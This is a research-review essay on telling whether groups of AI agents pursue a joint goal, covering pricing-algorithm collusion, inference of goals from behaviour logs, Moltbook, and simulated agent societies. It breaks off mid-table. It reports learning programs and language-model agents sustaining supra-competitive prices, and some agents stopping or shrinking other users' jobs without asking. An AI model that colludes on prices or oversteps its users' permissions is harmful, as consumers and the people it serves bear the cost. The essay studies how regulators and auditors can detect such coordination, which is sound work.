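A well-known 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues disturbed the outcome itself. Two simulated firms sold similar products, and a simple learning program set each firm's price. The programs could not communicate, and each saw only the two prices from the previous round. They learned to charge well above the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to undercut the other for a single round, the other cut its price too, and then both prices climbed back. Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as a scheme of reward and punishment that made undercutting unprofitable.

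Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs. After a forced cut, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and both prices returned in 1,006, usually within a few rounds. They then switched off learning and ran more tests on the same programs:

- When they forced one program to raise its price, the rival cut its own price in 960 pairs, much as it did after an undercut.
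- In 914 pairs, prices went back to the same place from every possible starting combination.
- When they paired programs from different training runs, prices lost 80% of their margin over the competitive level.
- The single-round cut lost money in 92% of pairs, but the most profitable way of undercutting raised a program's profit by 17.5% on average.

The second result means that prices in most pairs would have returned to their earlier level after any disturbance. The replacement test shows that the high prices depended on two particular programs having trained together. In all but one pair, at least one program could have gained by changing its own behavior, so by this measure the high prices in those pairs were not an equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues had counted about half of their own runs as equilibria. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso do not dispute that figure, but they argue that the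 programs kept prices high because they never tried the changes that would have been profitable.

The response to a forced deviation also varies between settings. *Impact of Price Inflation on Algorithmic Collusion Through Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) reports a response that looked like punishment in only 2 of 50 experiments. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) reports mixed results from simulated markets. In one scenario, the other sellers lowered their bids for a while and then returned to their old bids. The deviating seller kept its gains in another scenario.

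### Language models that set prices

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer gave GPT-4 the same pricing problem in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, updated August 2026). Two agents set prices for 300 rounds, and in each round they saw the prices from the previous 100. The researchers tested two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. One repeated that the agent should maximize long-run profit, and the other mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices than the second and to profits close to a monopolist's.

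Fish and colleagues then restarted runs from saved points after replacing an agent's notes with a sentence about either avoiding price wars or undercutting. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopolist's markup with the first sentence and fell by about the same amount with the second, so the notes did affect prices. An agent's price also tended to follow its competitor's previous price, by about 0.10 per unit under the first instructions and 0.02 under the second, which the researchers consider consistent with reward and punishment.

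Tran and Yu point out that prices also move together when each firm does what is best for itself in the current round. They calculate that such a firm would match 29–44% of a rival's price cut. A link of 0.10 is not a sign of punishment on its own, though it measures something different from the 29–44%. Tran and Yu therefore cloned running markets, forced one agent in the clone to cut its price by 10% for one round, and measured how much of that cut its rival matched in the next round.

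In one experiment, copies of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, learned to set prices against different rivals. Copies trained against a rival that repeated their last price learned to keep prices high, but ignored a forced cut in a rival's price. Copies trained against a rival that undercut them also learned to charge high prices, but matched the whole cut. When each kind was paired with itself, the two earned almost the same profit, about 96% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Only the copies trained against the undercutting rival enforced the high price, in four of nine training runs and mainly against large cuts. Tran and Yu tested nine models on pricing with prompts and no training, and only one punished price cuts. Most agents that wrote about price wars never started one.

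Tran and Yu checked their method on learning programs like Calvano's, which they treated as known punishers. Those programs passed because a price cut lasting one round drew a strong response and was unprofitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's results show that this can happen even when other ways of undercutting are profitable, so Tran and Yu's "punishes" verdict covers only the deviations they tried.

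### Punishment and joint goals

Even if an experimenter finds real punishment that deters every kind of undercutting, this is weak evidence that the two agents jointly aim for high total profit. If one price had been too low for a round, a single owner of both firms would restore it at once, because a price war would only lose money when there is nobody to deter. Punishment makes sense when the agents have separate interests and each needs a reason not to undercut the other. A strategic equilibrium provides that reason.

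A group agent might also punish its members, as companies discipline employees. Two pricing agents that had agreed on a target price and a response to cheating could use a price war to protect the target. Two selfish agents in equilibrium could respond the same way, so forcing a price cut cannot distinguish the two cases. As with the two servers, the experimenter needs a change that affects what is best for the group without changing each member's own incentives.

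The experimenter could also tell the agents that the next round is the last. A selfish agent then has no punishment to fear and should undercut its rivals, while agents that want high total profit should keep their prices up. Tran and Yu used a similar idea as a placebo, with agents for whom only the current round counted. If prices stay high in the last round, fear of punishment is not the reason, but the agents may have misunderstood the market or formed a habit. To check for this, the experimenter could add a control in which each agent faces a rival whose price is fixed. An agent that also fails to undercut there, when doing so would clearly raise its profit, is probably not keeping its price up for the group's sake.

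## Inferring a joint goal from records of behavior

Regulators and outside researchers usually can't remove a member from a group of AI agents or force one of them to cut its price. They have only a record of what the agents did. However long the record is, several goals may fit the same behavior, and something outside the group may make its members act alike.

### Several goals behind one record

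Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goal from its actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Ng and Russell (2000) with formally introducing the problem and recognizing that several goals can fit the same behavior.

For example, suppose a team of sales agents can offer each customer a discount or the full price. A discount leads to a sale 80% of the time, and the full price 40% of the time. The team may be pursuing either of two goals:

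- Sales: 1 point for each sale.
- Discounts: 0.8 points for each discount offered and 0.4 for each full-price offer, whether or not the customer buys.

Under either goal, a discount is worth 0.8 points on average and a full-price offer 0.4, so a team that maximizes its average score will behave the same way. We could not tell the goals apart even from a million records of this behavior. If customers then grow suspicious of discounts and accept only 30% of them, a team that wants sales should switch to full price, while a team that wants to give discounts should keep offering them.

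Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. Under the three models of behavior most common in the field, if an action's effects change in even one situation, some goals that fit the old behavior will lead to the wrong behavior afterward. A similar problem arises when a system weighs the future differently. Suppose a goal gives 9 points for starting a job and takes away 10 when the job ends one step later. For a team that counts the next step's points at 90% of their value, these cancel out, since 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, so they can't be inferred from the record. A team with the same goal that counts the next step's points at 50% would gain 4 points from every job it started, even a useless one.

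If conditions stay the same, ambiguity about an agent's goal may do no harm. One common model assumes that an agent chooses an option less often the worse it is. If that is true, all the goals that fit the record rank the agent's possible ways of behaving in the same order. But an investigator has to assume some such model. Skalse and Abate cite work by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that inferring the goal and the model together from a single stream of behavior always allows unsatisfactory solutions. For a group, the model also has to specify whether the group acts as one agent, because a badly coordinated team may look like one agent with a peculiar goal or several agents with ordinary goals.

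The constant goal that fits any behavior, which Jørgensen and colleagues connect to the same result, is only the extreme case of this ambiguity. Records from several different environments reduce it. In the sales example, a log covering the weeks before and after customers grew suspicious would distinguish between the two goals.

### A common cause

Two agents that never interact can seem to coordinate because they respond to the same thing. Suppose two firms each use an agent to set prices, and the wholesale price rises on a random half of all days. Each agent separately raises its price on 90% of the days when the wholesale price rises, and on 10% of the others. Both raise their prices on

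0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 41% of days,

and by the same arithmetic neither does on another 41%. They therefore make the same choice on 82% of days, although two unconnected agents that each raised prices half the time would match on only 50%.

An investigator who knows the wholesale price can look separately at the days when it rose. On those days each agent raises its price 90% of the time, and both do so 81% of the time, which is what independent choices would produce (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81). An investigator who had only the two price records could not distinguish this pattern from an agreement.

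### Riedl's test for an integrated group

Riedl tried to use agents' recorded choices to distinguish an integrated group from a mere collection of agents. The data came from the guessing game in which agents try to reach a hidden total, knowing only whether their last attempt was too high or too low. Each of ten agents names a whole number from 0 to 50 without being told how many others there are. Suppose the target is 85. If everyone guesses 9, the total is 90, and if everyone guesses 8, it is 80. Five agents could guess 9 and the other five 8 to reach 85, but nobody can tell each agent which number to guess.

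Riedl subtracts an equal share of the target from each guess, so an agent that guesses 9 here has a deviation of 0.5. The deviations add up to the group's error. The analysis then uses *time-delayed mutual information*, the kind of quantity that Krakauer and colleagues use to look for individuals. It measures how much the present reduces uncertainty about the future. Riedl's first score is

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

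where Vₜ is the group's error in round t and Xₖ,ₜ is agent k's deviation. A positive S means that the group's present error predicts its next error better than the members' separate deviations do when we add up their contributions. It is a sign of synergy, or information that several members carry jointly and none carries alone.

Suppose two agents each guess high or low by tossing a coin, and the error is large only when their guesses match. If large errors always follow large ones and small errors follow small ones, the present error completely predicts the next one, providing 1 bit of information. Neither agent's guess alone predicts the next error at all, so S = 1 − 0 = 1. If instead ten agents always make the same choice and each choice completely predicts the next error, S = 1 − 10 = −9. The score can therefore miss synergy in a group whose members also duplicate one another.

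A second score measures synergy between two agents. It divides the information that their current guesses carry about their next guesses into four parts: what only the first agent's guess carries, what only the second's carries, what both carry, and what they carry only in combination, which is the synergy. Riedl also measured how well three agents' guesses together predict the group's next error, as a sign that their behavior is aligned with the task.

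Short runs can produce positive scores by chance, so Riedl compared each run with shuffled copies of itself. One kind of shuffle swaps the guesses among the agents within each round. This keeps the group's total the same but removes any stable roles, such as one agent always guessing high. The other kind reorders blocks of rounds. Each guess still belongs to the agent that made it, but the links between distant rounds disappear.

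The main experiment ran a group of ten GPT-4.1 copies 600 times, 200 times with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt also gave each agent an invented identity, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third prompt added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

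By the first score, only about 3.5% of runs were significant at the 5% level, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. But when Riedl pooled the p-values from all the runs, the result was p < 10⁻¹⁶. These findings are compatible because pooling can add up many weak signals. If each of 600 runs had a p-value of 0.2, none would be significant alone, but the pooled p-value would be far below one in a billion. The other two measures gave more mixed results.

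| Prompt | Runs with significant synergy between pairs | Do three agents together predict the next error? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37% | No (p = 0.97) |
| Persona | 44% | No (p = 0.85) |
| Persona and thinking about others | 18% | Yes (p < 0.001) |

The agents prompted to think about others were the most aligned with the task but had the fewest runs with significant synergy between pairs, so synergy alone is poor evidence of a shared aim. Which agents show synergy also depends on the analysis. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three levels instead of two and compared the runs with simulated agents that search without coordinating, only the agents prompted to think about others still showed synergy between pairs.

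Success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts. Neither synergy nor duplication alone predicted success, but groups that had both did better. Riedl estimated that the instruction to think about others raised the success rate by 3.4 percentage points through its effect on synergy, but this was only marginally significant (p = 0.053). The pattern also varied by model. Groups of Gemini 2.0 Flash agents solved the game in 60–75% of runs, more than any of the other three models Riedl added as a check, but their pooled result on the first score was not significant (p = 0.66).

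The test therefore detects a tendency across many runs. Someone investigating one deployed group usually has only one history, and most single histories in this experiment would not have passed on either score. Riedl supplied the goal and needed to know the hidden target to calculate the group's error. An investigator who doesn't know what a group is aiming for would have to guess which quantity to track. The third prompt told the agents to complement one another, so their alignment shows that prompts can produce coordination, but not that a group would develop it unprompted.

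### Agreement and parallel conduct

Antitrust authorities have long had to distinguish agreements from merely parallel conduct. Two petrol stations on one street may charge the same price because their owners made a deal, because each owner follows the other's posted price, or because both pay the same wholesale price. In the United States, courts don't generally accept parallel prices alone as proof of an agreement. They look for *plus factors*, further facts that make an agreement more likely than independent choice. Examples are a motive to conspire, contacts between the firms, and conduct that would hurt a firm unless its rivals did the same, such as raising prices while demand is falling.

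Authorities and economists also use cartel screens, which are statistical searches for suspicious patterns. A screen might look for prices that barely move while costs change, or for bidders that seem to take turns winning contracts. Such patterns can have innocent causes, so a screen is better for deciding where to investigate than for proving an agreement.

Conduct against self-interest is the plus factor that applies best to AI agents. If an agent that earns credit for each job it finishes leaves the easy jobs to a slower teammate, its own goal doesn't explain that. But the agent may expect a favor in return. Even an agreement is not a joint goal if each member wants only its own profit, as in a cartel.

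Without access to the firms or their software, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred which German petrol stations had adopted pricing software that became widely available in 2017. Their paper, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, uses the price changes that stations have had to report to a public authority in real time since 2013. They looked for sudden changes in four measures of each station's behavior: how often it changed its prices, how fast it responded to rivals, and how it responded to crude oil prices and to the weather (Clark and Ershov, 2023). They classified a station as an adopter if its largest changes in at least two of these measures came within four weeks of each other. About a fifth of stations met this test, and most of these sudden changes came in the summer of 2017.

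Adopters might have raised their margins anyway, perhaps because they had better managers. The researchers therefore predicted whether each station would adopt the software from the share of its brand's stations that had, reasoning that a brand's headquarters often helps its stations pay for new technology. If a brand's decision has nothing to do with conditions at any one station, this method isolates the effect of the software. Adoption raised margins by about 15%.

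Margins rose only at stations with local rivals. This suggests that better demand forecasts were not the cause, since they should also help a station without rivals. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none did. In an earlier version of the paper (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021), margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted, which fits the idea that the software had to learn. In two-station markets where both had adopted, stations also became more likely to respond at once to a rival's price cut, but no more likely to do so after a price rise.

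This is strong evidence that the software weakened competition, and weaker evidence that the programs jointly aimed for high prices. Matching a rival's price cut can be the best response even for a station that cares only about today's sales. The stations may also have shared a software supplier. Harrington (2024) notes that software from one developer, a2i Systems, was widely adopted in Germany, and Clark and Ershov say that outsiders cannot directly observe which program a station uses. If neighboring stations ran the same program, it could have been a common cause of their prices. The estimated rise in margins for two-station markets where both stations adopted the software also changed, from 28% in an earlier working paper by Assad to 38% in the 2021 version.

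Clark and Ershov explain that competition authorities have focused on explicit communication because people's pricing rules are hidden and high prices have many causes. Software's pricing rules are in its code, so an authority could test them. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, propose a method for an auditor who can look up the price each of two programs would charge in any situation but has no training data or information about demand.

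Suppose two firms use programs that each choose a low, middle or high price after seeing the previous round's prices. If both keep charging the high price, the price record contains only one of the nine possible pairs of prices and doesn't show what would follow the other eight. An auditor who can query the programs can find which pair follows each of the nine. In one competitive equilibrium, every pair is followed immediately by both firms charging the low price. In one collusive equilibrium, the high pair is followed by itself, seven others are followed by the low pair, and the low pair is followed by the high pair. Almost every deviation from the high pair therefore leads to a round of low prices, which acts as a punishment, before both firms return to the high price.

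Eschenbaum and Meylahn turned this difference into measures of the diagram's shape. Across 1,800 pairs of learning programs with fifteen possible prices, the three main measures each had a correlation of between 0.57 and 0.67, in absolute value, with how far profits exceeded the competitive level. The measures miss one kind of collusion, in which a single deviation leads to low prices forever. In the three-price game, 27 of the 28 equilibria that the method classes as competitive are of this kind.

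### Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum meant only for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counts over two million registered agents. Within days of the opening, some accounts had discussed their own consciousness, founded a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism and published manifestos against humanity. To many observers, this activity seemed to show aims that the agents had developed together.

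People had more influence on Moltbook than its design implied. Li (2026) reports in *The Moltbook Illusion* that the security company Wiz found the site's database unprotected, with about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents. Anyone with an agent's key could post in its name.

*Let There Be Claws* (2026) concludes that public traces alone can't show how much of the agents' behavior comes from human prompting and how much from their own choices. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), which covers Moltbook's first three and a half days, found patterns familiar from human social networks, such as short chains of contacts between any two accounts. But such patterns can arise in many kinds of networks, so they aren't evidence of human-like social behavior.

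Li tried to use timing to distinguish autonomous posting from human-influenced posting. Agents on Moltbook run on a "heartbeat", waking at intervals of four hours or more to read the site and decide whether to post, but a person can prompt an agent at any moment. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by their average. For two sets of gaps with the same average, 4, 4, 4 and 6 hours give about 0.2, while 1, 1, 1 and 15 hours give over 1.3. Li classified accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest were in between.

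The measure probably undercounts autonomous agents. Suppose an agent wakes exactly every four hours and posts with probability p each time. Its score is √(1 − p), so an agent that posts half the times it wakes scores 0.71 and falls in the middle group. To count as autonomous, it would have to post more than three-quarters of the times it wakes. The measure would also misclassify a human-driven account as autonomous if its owner scheduled prompts at regular hours.

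Li used an outage to validate the timing classes, because neither the content of the posts nor the owners' profiles were clearly related to them. After the security breach, the site went offline on January 31 and came back on February 3, and all owners had to log their agents in again. Li calls this a 44-hour outage, although the start and end times in the paper are about 68 hours apart. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li infers that human-operated agents came back first, but elsewhere attributes a rise in the autonomous share over the following days to heartbeat agents resuming before human operators did. Since every account needed a person to log it in, an early return mainly shows that the owner was paying attention.

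Li also traced six popular themes to their first posts and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Li could classify only four of the six first posters. If 15.3% of accounts are autonomous, four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous one about half the time. The strongest case is the phrase "my human", which many accounts used for their owners. The site's own instruction file suggested that agents post about helping "your human", so what looked like a shared culture may have come from that file.

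Four accounts on Moltbook produced about a third of the comments Li collected, nearly all of them on February 5. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li concludes that one person's script ran all four accounts, although their comments varied more than one would expect from a single operator. In a log of comments, the accounts look like four agents working closely together.

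*Form Without Function* (2026) instead uses changes to the platform's instructions to sort the causes of the agents' behavior. When the operators changed hard limits, the agents' behavior changed overnight, but the agents largely ignored softer guidance. The paper attributes whatever changed with the instructions, such as the number of posts and the amount of spam, to those instructions. It attributes what stayed the same, such as a flattering tone and a uniform vocabulary, to the underlying models. This method is sensible, and it suggests that similar behavior across thousands of accounts often has a common source.

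Moltbook's agents showed little sign of adjusting to one another, as members of a group pursuing a joint goal would have to. In Li's data, 93.8% of comments replied to posts rather than to other comments, and only about 1% of the links formed when one account commented on another's post went both ways. Small groups could still have coordinated elsewhere, for example through private messages.

### Logs and natural experiments

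Checking for common causes takes the same log as testing for a Markov blanket, with everything each agent receives and sends. The difficulties in these studies suggest that an operator should also record:

- Every occasion on which an agent could have acted, including those when it did nothing. On Moltbook, a list of wake-ups would have separated an agent that often stays silent from one that a person prompts at odd hours.
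- What started each action, whether a schedule, another agent or a person.
- Each agent's owner and model version, with the dates of any changes.
- Outages, restarts and other interruptions. An agent that posts every four hours but loses 68 hours in the middle of twenty gaps would score about 1.9 on Li's measure unless the investigator leaves out the interruption.

Such a log contains private messages and business secrets. Eschenbaum and Meylahn point out that regulators have to weigh confidentiality against their ability to detect collusion, which is one reason to prefer methods that need less information.

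A good log also lets investigators use natural experiments, events that change part of a group without any experimenter.

| Event | Intervention it resembles | What else to check |
|---|---|---|
| One agent crashes | Knockout | Did heavy demand cause both the crash and the others' response? |
| The message service fails | Communication ablation | Did shared files and tools fail too? |
| A provider updates one agent's model | Replacement | Did the other agents get the update at the same time? |
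| Demand suddenly rises | Disturbance of the outcome | Did each agent's own incentives change? |
| An operator rewrites the instructions | Giving members new aims | Was the operator reacting to something the group had done? |

A natural experiment is most useful when it affects only some members of the group. Suppose a provider updates the model behind three of the ten agents that keep a queue near 100 jobs, and each of the three slows from 5 jobs an hour to 4. As with a knockout, the investigator can check whether the other seven speed up before the queue grows, which would mean they are responding to more than the queue. If the provider updates all ten at once, no unchanged agents remain for comparison, and any new pattern could come from the new model.

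## Simulated societies of language-model agents

Simulations avoid many of the problems of reading logs, because researchers choose the members, the instructions and the messages, and can run the same group many times. Since 2023, researchers have put language-model agents into invented towns, fishing villages and games, and have reported that the agents organize parties, agree on customs or look after a shared resource. Such behavior can look like a group pursuing a goal. It may come from the prompt, from human patterns the model learned in training, or from the interaction itself.

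### Three sources of an apparent goal

Suppose that twenty simulated villagers clean up a river together. This has three possible explanations, each with its own control. The researchers may have written that the villagers care about the river. The model may have been trained on many stories in which villagers clean up rivers. The villagers may have arrived at the idea by talking to one another.

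| Source | Control | Result that points to this source |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Delete the line about the river, or make it about a bridge | The cleaning stops, or moves to the bridge |
| Training | Replace the river with an invented device that costs as much to maintain but appears in no story | The villagers neglect the device |
| Interaction | Run each villager alone with the same prompt, then combine their choices | The villagers no longer turn up at the river |

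More than one control may change the result, because a group's behavior can depend on a combination of a hint in the prompt, a familiar story and conversation among the agents.

The agents' prompts and training are common causes of group behavior that appears to come from their interaction. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reports an audit of 576 simulations. Six recent models could tell what a simulation was about from its instructions 65.2% of the time, and 50.6% of the prompts contained constraints that settled the outcome in advance. In one simulation of how fake news spreads, the researchers had told the agents to show confirmation bias. When the auditors reran five experiments with stricter designs, the reported group behavior often vanished or reversed. However, a model that recognizes a simulation may still respond to what the other agents do, so recognition doesn't prove that it is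 acting out what it has read.

Changing the prompt can also show that the prompt did not cause a result. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) describes a simulated economy that produced a Phillips curve, the tendency of inflation to be low when unemployment is high. The researchers varied the wording of the prompt and the agents' reasoning step separately, and traced the curve to the reasoning.

A common cause, such as a shared prompt, can also look like interaction. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of nine agents chose whether to send requests to a resource called A. In some groups, all nine agents saw the same number in their prompts. The researchers then regrouped the same prompts so that the nine numbers in each group all differed. With the model Sol, A received about three quarters of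 the requests either way. But when all nine agents saw the same number, 17 of the 24 groups sent every request to A and the other seven sent it two or fewer.

### A party and a lake

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known early simulation, a town of 25 agents called Smallville. Each agent ran on GPT-3.5 and began with a one-paragraph biography. The researchers made one agent, Isabella, intend to hold a Valentine's Day party at a café from 5 to 7 p.m. She invited people, and the news spread. By the end of two simulated days, 12 other agents had heard about the party, and five of them had come. One guest, Maria, had invited Klaus, but the researchers had written into her biography that she had a crush on him.

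The goal here came from the prompt and spread through interaction among the agents. Much of the agents' other behavior, such as decorating the café and asking someone on a date, probably came from training. Park and colleagues also suspect that training models to follow instructions made the agents too agreeable. Isabella rarely turned down other agents' ideas for her party, such as a Shakespeare reading and a networking event.

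The researchers didn't test whether the group would get past an obstacle. They could change the simulated world while it ran, and when they set Isabella's stove to "burning", she turned it off, but that shows only one agent's persistence. To test the group, they could have closed the café on the afternoon of the party and checked whether the guests helped move the party.

Smallville also produced a pattern that nobody had seeded. As agents learned of a bar near the café, some started having lunch there, although the researchers had meant the bar for evenings. Park and colleagues treat this as an error. It would be odd to call lunch at the bar a goal of the town, because each agent was only choosing somewhere to eat.

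*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gave agents a resource they could destroy. Five copies of one model fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches at the same time, learn what everyone caught, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. From a full lake, the five can catch 50 tons in total and the lake will refill, but if they catch 70, the remaining 30 grow only to 60. Fishing ends if the stock falls below 5 tons. Two other versions replace the fish, one with pasture and the other with clean river water.

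The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full 12 months in 53% of runs, and most models never did. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to current ones. The instructions and information the researchers gave the agents matter more. They told every agent to optimize its own income over many months. Each fisherman earns more in the long run if the lake lasts, so five far-sighted, selfish agents would have reason to preserve it. Adding a sentence to each agent's memory that stated how much everyone could take before the resource shrank made the resource last four months longer on average.

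Piatti and colleagues also ran the simulation without conversations, using the four models that had managed the resource best. Without them, the agents overused the resource by 22%. When the researchers asked models to choose a catch alone, even the best model chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. The agents' conversations therefore contributed to the outcome.

In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into sustainable fishing before a fifth joined them with instructions to maximize its own profit and disregard the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted 12 months fell from 53% to 33%. In one of the better runs, the newcomer took a large catch at first and smaller ones after the others had talked to it. The groups could restrain a greedy member, but not reliably.

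A sharper test would be whether the other four catch less to compensate. If the newcomer keeps taking 30 tons from a full lake, the others can take only 20 tons between them without depleting it, or 5 each instead of 10. Agents that each want income have a reason to object to this, while a group that aims to save the lake should accept the smaller catch.

### A convention that nobody chose

The fishermen's instructions favored preserving the lake. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied which of several arbitrary letters a population would settle on, an outcome that no instruction favored.

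In one experiment, software repeatedly paired up agents from a population of 24 copies of one model. Both agents in a pair picked a letter from the same ten, which were shown to each agent in a random order. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent saw only its own last five rounds. The researchers told it to maximize its own points and didn't mention a wider population. With three of the four models tested, all the agents were using the same letter by about the fifteenth round of pairings. Populations of 200 also reached agreement.

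The researchers built in a reward for matching but did not specify which letter to choose, yet populations favored some letters over others. To find out why, they cut the list to Q and M and studied single agents running on Llama-3.1-70B. An agent with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with no preference. By its third round, it chose M 56.3% of the time.

The preference came from how agents responded to mixed experiences. An agent that had said M to a partner's Q, and then Q to a partner's M, chose M next 85% of the time. With Q and M swapped in that history, an agent chose Q only 45% of the time. Agents that leaned toward M then met one another, and the preference grew.

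The team also added holdouts, agents that always used the other letter, to see how many it would take to overturn an agreement. Populations of Llama-3-70B gave up their weaker letter when 2% of the agents were holdouts, or one agent in a group of 48. Llama-2 populations needed the most, 67%. When there were too few holdouts, the population stayed in a mixed state. Populations of Llama-3.1-70B that had agreed on Q switched to M without any holdouts.

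In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object that the agents may be reproducing research from their training data. They showed the game to 14 models, and most recognized it as a coordination game and identified repeating a successful choice as a good strategy. Fewer predicted that everyone would converge. They suggest using a game absent from the training data as a control, but doubt that researchers can easily invent one that is also worth studying.

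In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) report that every model they asked assumed the game had only two players. Always repeating a successful letter makes sense with one partner, but in a population it could leave different pairs stuck on different letters. A memorized script also wouldn't explain why a few holdouts can overturn an agreement.

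The reply is persuasive about the choice of letter, because it is hard to see what in the training data would favor M over Q. It is less persuasive about why the agents agree at all, since the prompt rewards matching and models trained on text about this kind of game may match more readily.

### The strongest case and its simplest rival

The Llama-3.1 populations are probably the strongest case of a simulated society pursuing a goal that nobody assigned. No one told the agents to use M, and agents without a history had no detectable preference for it. Yet populations drifted toward M from a blank start and moved to it even after everyone had agreed on Q, which looks like equifinality (reaching the same end state from different starting points).

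The simplest rival is that each agent follows the others and leans slightly toward M. Physicists use a rule of this kind to describe magnets. Let m be the share of agents choosing M minus the share choosing Q. Each agent then chooses M with probability

½ [1 + tanh(βm + h)],

where β is how strongly agents follow the majority, h is their lean toward M, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1.

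In an invented example with β = 2 and h = 0.6, every agent in a large group starts on Q, and all the agents choose again each round. Only 6% choose M in the first round, but this rises to 14% after five rounds, 29% after ten and 98% after fourteen. With h = 0.4, most of the group would stay on Q indefinitely, with about 6% choosing M at any time. The agents follow the same fixed rule throughout, and the group leaves Q because a Q majority is not stable at h = 0.6.

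Experiments support this kind of explanation. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that a tanh curve with a majority force and a bias described how agents in groups of 20 to 500 chose between opinions. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that, above a critical size, simulated populations playing a coordination game behave as predicted by a model that averages over their members.

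The size of a simulated society alone is weak evidence that it has a group goal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) discusses AgentSociety, a simulation with over 10,000 agents, and OASIS, which can run up to a million. But *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* argues that for many questions about a whole society, researchers can replace each language model with a stand-in that needs less compute and is fitted to a small number of the model's answers. If a society of these stand-ins behaves the same way, we don't need a goal held by the society as a whole to explain the behavior.

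We could still say that the Llama-3.1 population "wants" M, since this predicts where the population ends up. The rule also predicts, among other things, how large a minority it would take to stop the population from ending up there.

An experiment could further distinguish the two explanations. Suppose six of the 24 agents always say Q, and everyone can see whom they are playing. Agents that seek points only for themselves should learn to say Q to those six, which earns 100 points, and M to everyone else. A population that aimed at universal use of M would keep saying M to the six, losing 50 points each time, as long as converting them seemed possible. Until someone finds such behavior, the agents' pursuit of their own points is the better explanation.

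### One agent for everyone, or one agent each

Agents in real workplaces often serve different people who share a scarce resource. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared one agent serving all the users with teams in which each user had their own agent. They tested up to five recent models in 77 scenarios across four settings. No agent in a team had instructions to serve the group. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5.

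| What the users shared | One agent for everyone | One agent each, with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight budget for AI use | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for merging code before a deadline | 92% | 81% |
| Full clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% |

The first two rows give the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible. The third gives the share of urgent patients for whom the clinic found a timely appointment and rebooked any patient they displaced. In the fourth setting, where agents placed group orders and bookings, the single agent honored a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

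In the budget setting, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the code queue, the teams rarely put the most valuable changes first. The Opus 5 agents did about as well as a team with a leader, which slightly outperformed the single agent, once the researchers told them the order of priority. So the agents could carry out a common plan but hadn't produced one themselves.

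Cutting the messages lowered the Opus 5 teams' score from 30% to 7% in the budget setting. In the clinic, teams using four of the five models did as well or better without messages, probably because the agents could still read one another's patient notes. In the group orders, the request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it in view when ordering in only 47–67% of cases.

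The clinic also had an accidental knockout, because the software retired any agent that gave five empty replies in a row. This happened often in teams of GPT-5.6-terra agents without messages. At least 63 urgent patients then had calls go unanswered, and none got an appointment in time. A group that aimed to see urgent patients should have covered for its missing members, although the remaining agents may not have known anyone was missing.

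Separate agents therefore don't pursue a common goal by default, even when they are copies of one model and can talk to each other. A good group result wouldn't prove that they share a goal. For example, GPT and Qwen agents in the budget setting often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking, and runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it.

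The single agent also had every request in one place, so the comparison doesn't show that separate users caused the whole gap. The coding teams in *Aligning AI Teams* worked on a single job and still tended to do worse than one agent. A useful control would give each agent in a team all the users' requests and tell it to serve everyone. If the gap remained, it would come from splitting the work among several agents rather than from their separate aims.

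### Which criteria the studies tested

| Study | Equifinality | Persistence | Removal of members | Message cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Untested | Untested for the group | Untested | Untested |
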